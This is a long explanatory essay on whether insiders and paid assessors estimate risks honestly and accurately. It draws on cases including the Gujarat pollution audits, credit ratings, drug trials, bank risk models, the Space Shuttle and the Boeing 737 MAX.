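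From 2000, panels of independent experts estimated long-run growth and the price of copper, Chile's main export, and the government based its budget on those estimates. Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms.

More evidence comes from independent fiscal councils, public bodies that check or produce official forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro-area countries where an independent body provided the budget forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. But governments that want honest forecasts may be more willing to create a council, so part of the difference may predate the council.

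Independent forecasters can also make the same mistakes as everyone else. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the official forecasts since 2010, repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity that did not come. It had no obvious reason to please the government, but like many other forecasters, it expected productivity growth to return to its earlier rate.

### When inside knowledge outweighs inside optimism

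A forecaster's average squared error is the square of their bias plus the variance of their errors around that bias. Suppose a manager's profit forecasts are 10% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. Her typical error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14%. An unbiased outsider who knows less, and whose errors have a standard deviation of 20%, does worse, with a typical error of 20%. If the manager's bias doubles to 20%, her typical error rises to about 22% and the outsider does slightly better.

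Inside knowledge is more useful when outsiders make large errors. Maslar, Serfling and Shaikh (2021), in *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts by managers from 2002 to 2017. Managers' accuracy relative to analysts rose by about 6.5% in the recession of 2007–2009. Analysts usually have the advantage when events affect the whole economy, but a recession hits some companies much harder than others, and managers can see this in their orders before anyone else. Share prices also reacted over 28% more strongly than in normal times to the same amount of news in managers' forecasts, mostly when the news was bad. The study covers only one recession, so the result may not hold for others.

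Outsiders can be biased too, particularly about the distant future. Cusatis and Woolridge (2008), in *The Accuracy of Analysts' Long-Term Earnings Per Share Growth Rate Forecasts*, found that analysts' forecasts of earnings growth over 20 years were consistently too optimistic and about twice the growth rate of the economy. Analysts were especially reluctant to predict that earnings would fall.

An outsider who knows the manager's usual bias can do better than either of them. In the example, subtracting the manager's bias leaves a typical error of only 10%, whether the bias was 10% or 20%. This works only if the bias is stable, but the official budget forecasts became more biased in booms, when an accurate warning would have been most useful. The outsider also needs a record of past forecasts. A company that forecasts its earnings every quarter makes 20 forecasts in five years, but the sponsor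 of a tunnel may build only one, so the outsider has to estimate the bias from forecasts for other sponsors' tunnels.

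## What happens when the outside assessor is chosen and paid by the party assessed?

Outside assessors often depend on the party under review for work. Companies hire their own financial auditors, bond issuers hire the agencies that rate their bonds, and AI developers often choose who tests their models. Like the dam inspector who needs the owner to hire him again, such an assessor can gain or lose from the verdict even if the event itself wouldn't affect him. How much this distorts reports is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer at the time, but a team of economists found a way to do it in the Indian state of Gujarat.

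### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a firm's certificate for a false report. But a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories said they paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

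Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the factories under the ordinary system and randomly assigned the rest to a reform with four parts:

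- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

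At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that they might.

The ordinary audits understated pollution and did little to show the regulator which factories were clean. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges' repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors placed 73% of factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors also missed many very clean factories, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

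In repeat measurements across all pollutants, 55.7% of readings at factories in the ordinary system were within the limits. Auditors' reports showed compliance 28.8 percentage points more often. The reform cut this gap by 23.4 points, leaving about 5. A 2012 draft of the paper gave the same results as 29 and 23 points and described the bias as essentially eliminated, but the published version is more cautious. Auditors under the reform still placed 39% of their soot and dust readings just under the limit, whereas 14% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

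Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator seldom closed a factory or cut off its electricity unless its pollution was many times the limit.

### The same auditor under both systems

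Duflo and colleagues could check whether the reform worked by attracting more honest or more skilled auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limits at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, since the firm had the same skills at both. Nor can a higher income on its own, because the firm could have spent the extra money on its work at either factory.

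That comparison uses only the auditors' reports. A stricter version subtracts the repeat measurement from each report to account for real differences in pollution between factories. The result was in the same direction, but its p-value was 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

It is harder to say which part of the reform mattered, because Duflo and colleagues had too small a sample to test the parts separately and introduced them as a package. They think the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no checks could keep the money and measure nothing, or accept a bribe from the factory. Even with checks, an auditor who needed factories to hire him would benefit from a reputation for leniency.

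Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, and the timing gives some evidence that this affected their reports. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments started, with no similar jump at the other factories. But Duflo and colleagues did not randomise when the payments started, so this result assumes that nothing else changed the auditors' reports at the reformed factories then. There is also tentative evidence that the checks themselves mattered, because audit firms became more accurate at ordinary factories after one of their clients in that group had a repeat visit.

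The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for independence alone, because the reform removed the auditors' stake in the verdict and gave them a stake in accuracy at the same time. The reform also relied on repeat measurements. A college can take another sample of waste water ten days later, but there is no equivalent way to recheck an estimate of the chance that a dam will fail.

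### Credit ratings

A credit rating estimates the risk that a borrower will not repay, with AAA as the safest grade. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but now the bond's issuer usually pays. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied this change at Standard & Poor's, which began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, according to the researchers' summary of their work, so its rating of the same bond could serve as a benchmark.

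When S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce that pattern. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Determining which ratings were more accurate would require comparing them with later defaults.

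*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions that two teams at one of the three leading agencies made about collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans and bonds that a bank divides into slices and sells to investors. Holders of the AAA slice are paid first, so they lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults, which is much more likely if the loans tend to default together. The ratings team dealt with the banks and set the original grade, and a separate surveillance team monitored the CDO afterwards. Both teams used the same model but entered their own assumptions.

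Griffin and Tang examined 355 CDOs for which the first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance team's estimate of the correlation between defaults was on average 14.9% higher than the one used in the rating. The team also judged the assets to be at least one grade worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one grade better in 9.9%. The more the team raised the correlation estimate, the further the AAA slices were later downgraded. Its lower grades for the assets did not predict downgrades.

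Griffin and Tang think the teams most likely disagreed because surveillance analysts had less of a conflict of interest. They also expected the surveillance team to have less discretion over its assumptions, which may have contributed. Several other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Banks sometimes finished filling a pool after the agency had rated it, but the teams also disagreed about pools that were already full. The disagreement was already large before the mortgage market worsened in 2007. Surveillance analysts could have been more talented or had more resources, but people in the industry thought the ratings team had better pay and more staff.

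By the surveillance team's figures, about one in five CDOs had an AAA slice that did not deserve the rating. The agency does not seem to have acted on this. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its main model supported. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, and those CDOs later suffered worse downgrades.

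Still, the two teams' estimates were much closer to each other than to what happened. Using the model, the ratings team estimated that an AAA slice had to withstand a loss of 32.5% of the pool on average, and the surveillance team's assumptions added only 1.6 percentage points. Yet the draft of the Gujarat paper cites an International Monetary Fund figure that 80% of the CDOs S&P had rated AAA in 2005–2007 were below investment grade by mid-2009. The conflict of interest made the ratings worse, but removing it would probably have left most of the error. The surveillance analysts had little reason to please the banks, but they seem to have shared much of the optimism about housing that led mortgage traders to buy second homes.

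### Securities analysts

Many analysts who advise investors work for banks that also earn fees from the companies the analysts cover, for example by selling the companies' new shares. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) compared analysts whose banks had such ties with analysts whose banks did not. Analysts with ties gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher.

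The likely reason is that anyone can check an earnings forecast within months. A recommendation to buy a share has no date or figure attached, so an analyst can defend it for years.

The difference also helps to show whether these analysts believed what they wrote. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should recommend its shares too warmly and also forecast its earnings too high. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2014) found that analysts with ties tended instead to combine overly positive recommendations with less optimistic earnings forecasts, which they call speaking "in two tongues". This pattern looks like strategic reporting. A modest earnings forecast also doesn't prove that an analyst is independent, because managers like forecasts that their company can easily beat.

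Business ties to the companies being assessed did not make all recommendations worse. Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman (2007) compared investment banks with independent research firms between 1996 and 2003. The independent firms' buy recommendations did better than the banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations were better than the independent firms' by about 4.5 points a year. Perhaps analysts who are reluctant to criticise a company do so only when the evidence is strong, which makes their criticism more informative.

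Conflicts of interest may usually distort assessments less than they did in the scandals of the internet boom. Griffin and Tang write that analysts knowingly inflated their ratings of internet companies whose shares their banks were selling. But they also quote a 2007 review by Hamid Mehran and René Stulz, which concluded that academic studies of large samples find weaker and often more benign effects of such conflicts than journalists and politicians do.

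### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Andreas Lundh and co-authors (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they were no worse on standard measures of quality, such as how patients were allocated to treatments, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

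Part of the gap may have a cause other than bias. Large trials are expensive, so companies have a reason to pay mainly for those they expect to succeed. A public body might test an old drug for a new purpose even if it thinks success is less likely.

This can't explain the results of trials that compare rival drugs directly. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% of the industry-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. One company's drug would beat a competitor's in the company's own trial and lose to it in the competitor's. A company can do this without falsifying any data, for instance by giving the rival drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects.

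Companies can also choose what to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the American drug regulator's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of these were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. Readers of the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was about half. Selecting which results to publish, and how to present them, can mislead readers even if every published measurement is correct.

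Tamar Oostrom (2024) made a comparison similar to the one between auditors in Gujarat, using psychiatric drugs that researchers had tested against the same alternatives in several trials with different sponsors. A drug appeared 36% more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Since the drugs were the same, manufacturers picking better drugs to test can't explain the difference. The effect shrank as rules requiring companies to register trials in advance took hold, which suggests that selective publication was an important cause.

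### When the conflict changes the belief

An assessor who knows the truth but hides it may tell it if the incentives change, but this is less likely if a conflict of interest has changed what the assessor believes. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) tested for such a change in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Their participants read the same information about a company for sale, then estimated its value on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. They also gave private estimates, which could earn them money if accurate.

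Participants' estimates favoured their own side both in public and in private. Anyone who had only been serving a client should have dropped the bias in private, when they were paid for accuracy and the client could not see their answer. Moore and colleagues concluded that most participants believed their own biased estimates. Some may only have wanted to stay consistent with their public estimates, but that would also make it harder to get an honest estimate from them later.

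Self-deception by the assessor is a worse problem than the one Crawford and Sobel describe, in which the sender knows the truth. An assessor who has deceived herself has no accurate estimate to give. A professional oath or a promise of confidentiality would not help much, since she already thinks she is being honest.

Professionals can also be biased toward a client, even an imaginary one. Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore (2002) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm some ambiguous accounts to judge. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

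Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, telling some they were working for the prosecution and others they were working for the defence. All of them had the same files. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was larger on a scale that depends heavily on the expert's judgement of the offender's personality than on one based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

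Engelmann and colleagues found that wishful thinking grows when the evidence is ambiguous. This may explain why the Gujarat auditors changed their reports so readily. It is hard to deceive oneself about a sulphur dioxide reading, so the auditors who submitted false figures were mostly either lying or not measuring. An expert who judges the safety of a new and complicated system can far more easily reach the client's preferred answer in good faith.

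### Does reputation keep paid assessors honest?

Rating agencies have long answered these criticisms by arguing that their business depends so heavily on their reputation with investors that no single fee is worth risking it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* summarises this argument, but also notes that several studies have found higher ratings when the issuer pays.

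The defence depends on how likely a lenient assessor is to get caught. Suppose an inspector would lose a $50,000 contract by reporting that a dam is unsafe, but would lose his whole $2 million practice if he approved the dam and it collapsed. If the chance of a collapse is 1%, approving the dam costs him $20,000 on average, so he gains by approving it even though his reputation is worth 40 times the fee. If someone competent rechecked one in five of his reports, and a false report ended his career, approving the dam would cost him $400,000 on average.

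Reputation should therefore work better for frequent, checkable judgements than for rare disasters. The analysts' earnings forecasts and the CDO ratings, whose errors took years to appear, both fit this pattern. The rating agencies were famous and had a great deal to lose, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that they raised their ratings above what their models supported when a competitor had used more lenient assumptions. A second opinion did not protect investors either, since AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

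Some evidence favours the defence. Amanda Cowen, Boris Groysberg and Paul Healy (2006) found that analysts at banks that sold new shares were less optimistic than analysts at brokers that did not, and analysts at the most prestigious banks were particularly restrained. Cowen and colleagues attribute this to reputation. But the brokers also had a conflict of interest, because they earned commissions when customers traded, and optimistic advice encourages customers to buy.

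A good reputation also had some value in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had hired under the ordinary system. Fifteen reported less pollution than the repeat measurements found, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The firms ranged from showing no bias to understating pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. The head of the regulator said his staff knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

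Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, but with so few firms the difference could easily be due to chance. The same difference in accuracy was associated with about 22% fewer costly penalties for the factories audited. Duflo and colleagues think that relatively clean factories hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

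The dirtier factories generally chose less accurate auditors, and there were enough of these auditors to keep average reported pollution far too low. According to the 2012 draft, many of the auditors whom the regulator respected most had cut back or closed their auditing business and moved into consulting.

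## How accurately have organisations estimated the dangers of their own products and facilities?

An organisation that assesses its own product may want a regulator or its customers to believe that the product is safe, even though it has no client to please. The harms are usually too rare for anyone to check the estimates. Large banks are an exception, because they estimate the chance of default for thousands of borrowers and find out within a year which of them defaulted.

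### Banks that rate their own loans

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which comes from its shareholders. Capital absorbs losses when loans go bad, so regulators set a minimum. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, because the same profit then gives shareholders a higher return.

International rules once required banks to hold about €8 of capital for every €100 they lent to a company without collateral, however risky the company was. The Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula set by regulators turns that estimate into a capital requirement, which is lower when the estimate is lower.

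*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined data on 1,603 banks in Germany, 45 of which adopted the new approach of using their own risk models to set capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans for which its risk estimate determined the capital requirement and others for which its estimate did not yet affect it.

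| Loans of at least €1.5 million, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet count |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated the default rate in all five years when their estimates affected their capital requirements. Their other estimates were close to the actual rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same company in the same year, and found that banks put the company's chance of default 22% to 29% lower if the estimate affected their capital requirements.

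The errors were largest where banks had most to gain. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small reduction in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average stated risk was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Using the actual rate would have raised the capital requirement from €1.90 to €6.10 per €100 of unsecured lending. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times the stated risk. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks, and the best-capitalised banks did not understate the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that accurate estimates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

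The models used to set capital requirements ranked borrowers by default risk slightly more accurately than the others, probably because supervisors approved the best models first. But their predicted default rates were less accurate, so a regulator who tested only the ranking would have missed the problem.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported. They charged more for the loans whose risks they had understated, even when lending to the same company in the same year. A bank that had deceived itself about a borrower would have charged too little, so this looks more like strategic reporting than wishful thinking. But Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from loan balances and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Interest rates also depend on other things, such as how much the bank expects to recover after a default.

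The understatement came mainly from new loans, rather than from banks lowering their estimates for existing loans once those estimates began to count. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped entering unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a borrower's management, into their models. Nobody would have had to falsify a figure, and the loan officer who set the interest rate could still have known about the doubts.

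American evidence supports the same conclusion. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, in which several banks share one loan and each estimates the loan's risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risks, especially for large, risky loans and for borrowers that were hard for outsiders to judge. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that the estimates were less informative. An earlier version of the paper found that banks' average estimates for a whole portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point.

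Supervisors can require a bank to revise a model that keeps predicting too few defaults, and can penalise the bank by requiring it to hold more capital. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, concludes from records of such revisions that the penalties are too weak to stop misreporting. Banks lose their own money when a borrower defaults, but that risk did not make their reports accurate. It may well have improved their private judgements, if the interest rates reflect those judgements.

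### Engineers and managers on the Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas burned through a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

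Space shuttles were lost on 2 of 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of space shuttle operations, later said the estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000, but that figure is not much easier to defend.

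The two groups had used different methods. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, started from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of almost 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters.

The managers' figure was closer to a target than to an estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traced it to a 1985 safety analysis by NASA's Johnson Space Center. Staff there had rated a fracture in the booster's casing or joints as "remote", which a separate table defined as 1 in 100,000. Soon after the accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that the risk was 1 in 100,000 "and that is our design objective". Asked how NASA had reached the number, he said it came from engineering judgement.

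NASA had also received better estimates and overruled or ignored them. An outside contractor, J. H. Wiggins, found that similar boosters had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing its work told it to assume 1 in 1,000 instead and also to consider 1 in 10,000, because it considered the Shuttle's boosters newer and better made. A 1983 study for the US Air Force criticised this as arbitrary and estimated the boosters' failure rate at about 1 in 100.

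### Which insiders were right?

It would be too simple to conclude that people closest to the hardware judge it best. Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
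| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but their estimate of the risk was about 33 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, but that does not settle who was right. Marshall's estimate of 1 in 300 implies a 64% chance of such a record, while the independent engineer's estimate of 1 or 2 in 100 implies a chance of between 7% and 26%. The independent engineer may have been too pessimistic, although NASA also improved the engines over the years.

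Even the estimate of 1 in 100 for the whole Shuttle was probably too low for the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The result for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. If so, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before the Challenger disaster.

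This estimate was made in hindsight, by people who knew which parts had failed. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight, without that knowledge, would have found only about a fifth of the risk. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in its last years, said there was "no way to know at the time" (Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*). But Robert Weatherwax, who co-wrote the Air Force study, had estimated the risk for the whole Shuttle at 1 in 35 in 1983. He came much closer than anyone in NASA's management by relying on the record of earlier rockets.

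Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they did not talk enough to their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected misconduct too. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that, after studying the launch decision, she concluded that managers had followed the rules and made an honest mistake. They had grown used to damaged O-rings, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

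According to Feynman, NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings because hot gas on an earlier flight had eroded one to only a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, yet it seemed more acceptable after each safe landing.

NASA still somewhat underestimated the Shuttle's risk after the fatal Challenger accident, despite making formal estimates with better methods. An unpublished estimate in 1998 put the chance of losing a crew at 1 in 234. Late that year, NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank to comply with a rule against using Freon. Benjamin and colleagues report that the change unexpectedly raised the total risk by about 80%, because more debris hit the Shuttle. Foam debris destroyed Columbia just over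 four years later.

The part of NASA responsible for the Shuttle's flight software seems to have judged its own work well. An independent group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and NASA treated any error the group found as serious. Feynman did not see in the software work the slow decline in standards that he had seen with the boosters and engines. He also noted that managers wanted to cut back testing because the tests found so few errors.

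### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees paid by the company examine designs and approve them on the FAA's behalf. They usually know the aircraft far better than the FAA's staff do, which is the main argument for the arrangement. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

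The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a new flight-control program called MCAS. It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA eventually delegated approval of MCAS to Boeing as well. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

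In its hazard analysis, Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had presented pilots with the MCAS activation alone, without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

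Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report from a congressional investigation. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. As with the Shuttle, useful evidence inside the organisation did not change the official assessment.

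In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, if nobody fixed the system, there would be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to a malfunction. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.

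The FAA estimated a much higher risk than Boeing's original analysis had, but its estimate may still have been too low. It assumed a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft, and the second crash came within five months, when airlines had fewer than 400. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but it suggests that the FAA was also relying too heavily on the pilots.

### An animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

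The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs. Congress would not release construction money without a risk assessment and an independent review by the National Research Council, so the department had a strong stake in the findings.

The review committee calculated a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside at some point in the laboratory's planned 50 years, with an estimated economic cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. It did this mainly by combining figures from the department's own 2010 assessment, and needed no secret information.

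The department improved the design and produced a new assessment in 2012, which put the 50-year risk at 0.11%, more than 600 times lower than the earlier estimate. The estimated yearly risk fell from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 45,000. A second review committee welcomed the design changes but did not accept the figure. It found that the department had used unrealistically low rates of human error and had treated safeguards as independent when they were not.

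Assuming that safety barriers fail independently can make a risk look much smaller than it is. If a virus has to get past three barriers and each fails 1 time in 100, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million, provided the failures are unrelated. But if careless maintenance or a power cut disables all three 1 time in 1,000, the true risk is about a thousand times higher.

The committee gave no figure of its own, and the laboratory has not been open long enough to show who was right. But escapes elsewhere make 0.11% hard to believe. In 1978 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the high-security laboratory on Plum Island, New York, though it did not reach the mainland. In 2007 the virus leaked from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through damaged drains, and infected nearby farms.

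### When the alarm was too loud

Insiders sometimes warn of the dangers of their own work instead of playing them down. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on strict precautions, which became the basis of US government guidelines the next year.

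The researchers were delaying their own experiments, and they would have been among the first people infected in any outbreak. Many of them later thought they had exaggerated the danger. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon campaigned against the restrictions. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of the work could not easily become a germ that causes epidemics. The government relaxed the rules over the following years, and no epidemic followed.

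Molecular biologists knew how to move genes between organisms, but most knew much less about how bacteria spread. Outsiders who understood this corrected their estimate of the danger downwards. The scientists at Asilomar had reasons besides caution, since writing their own rules helped them avoid stricter ones from politicians. They never put a probability on the danger, so nobody can say how wrong they were. The precautions may partly explain why there was no disaster in the first years, but that explanation became weaker as laboratories dropped the precautions.

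NASA's aversion to risk estimates began with one that seemed far too high. During the Apollo programme, it asked General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely, and General Electric put it at less than 5%. According to IEEE Spectrum, NASA's administrator feared that publishing the number could do "irreparable harm", and ended the work. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million.

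But the estimate described an early stage of the project, and Jones argues that awareness of the danger led engineers to make Apollo much safer. If he is right, the estimate may have proved too pessimistic partly because engineers responded to it. NASA instead concluded from Apollo's success that careful design made such estimates unnecessary, so it collected little of the data that could have corrected its managers' view of the Shuttle.

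### How typical are these cases?

Writers on risk mostly choose cases in which something went wrong, which can make even accurate forecasters look foolish. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a plant with a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimates it correctly. Over 20 years, about 20 of the plants will have a disaster. A book about those 20 would cover only organisations that had estimated a low risk and then had a disaster.

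Selection of this kind cannot explain the error in the Shuttle estimate of 1 in 100,000. If that estimate were right, only about one in a million comparable programmes would lose two vehicles in 135 flights. Selection could easily explain smaller errors. The 737 MAX, for example, would be much less famous if the faulty sensors had failed a few years later, after Boeing had changed the software.

The Reactor Safety Study, sponsored by the US government in the 1970s, estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melting in each year that a reactor operates. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Cores melted in three reactors at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents makes the rate nearly seven times the prediction. However, the study covered American reactors, and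 Chernobyl had a very different design. Benjamin and colleagues also argue that only Fukushima resulted from a kind of failure the study had considered. By that count, there was one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years, so the study was about right on the dangers it included but underestimated the total risk because it left others out.

Such omissions are particularly likely with new technology, because an organisation has the least experience of its product when it first has to say how dangerous the product is. Benjamin and colleagues found that, across 19 families of launch rockets, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run.

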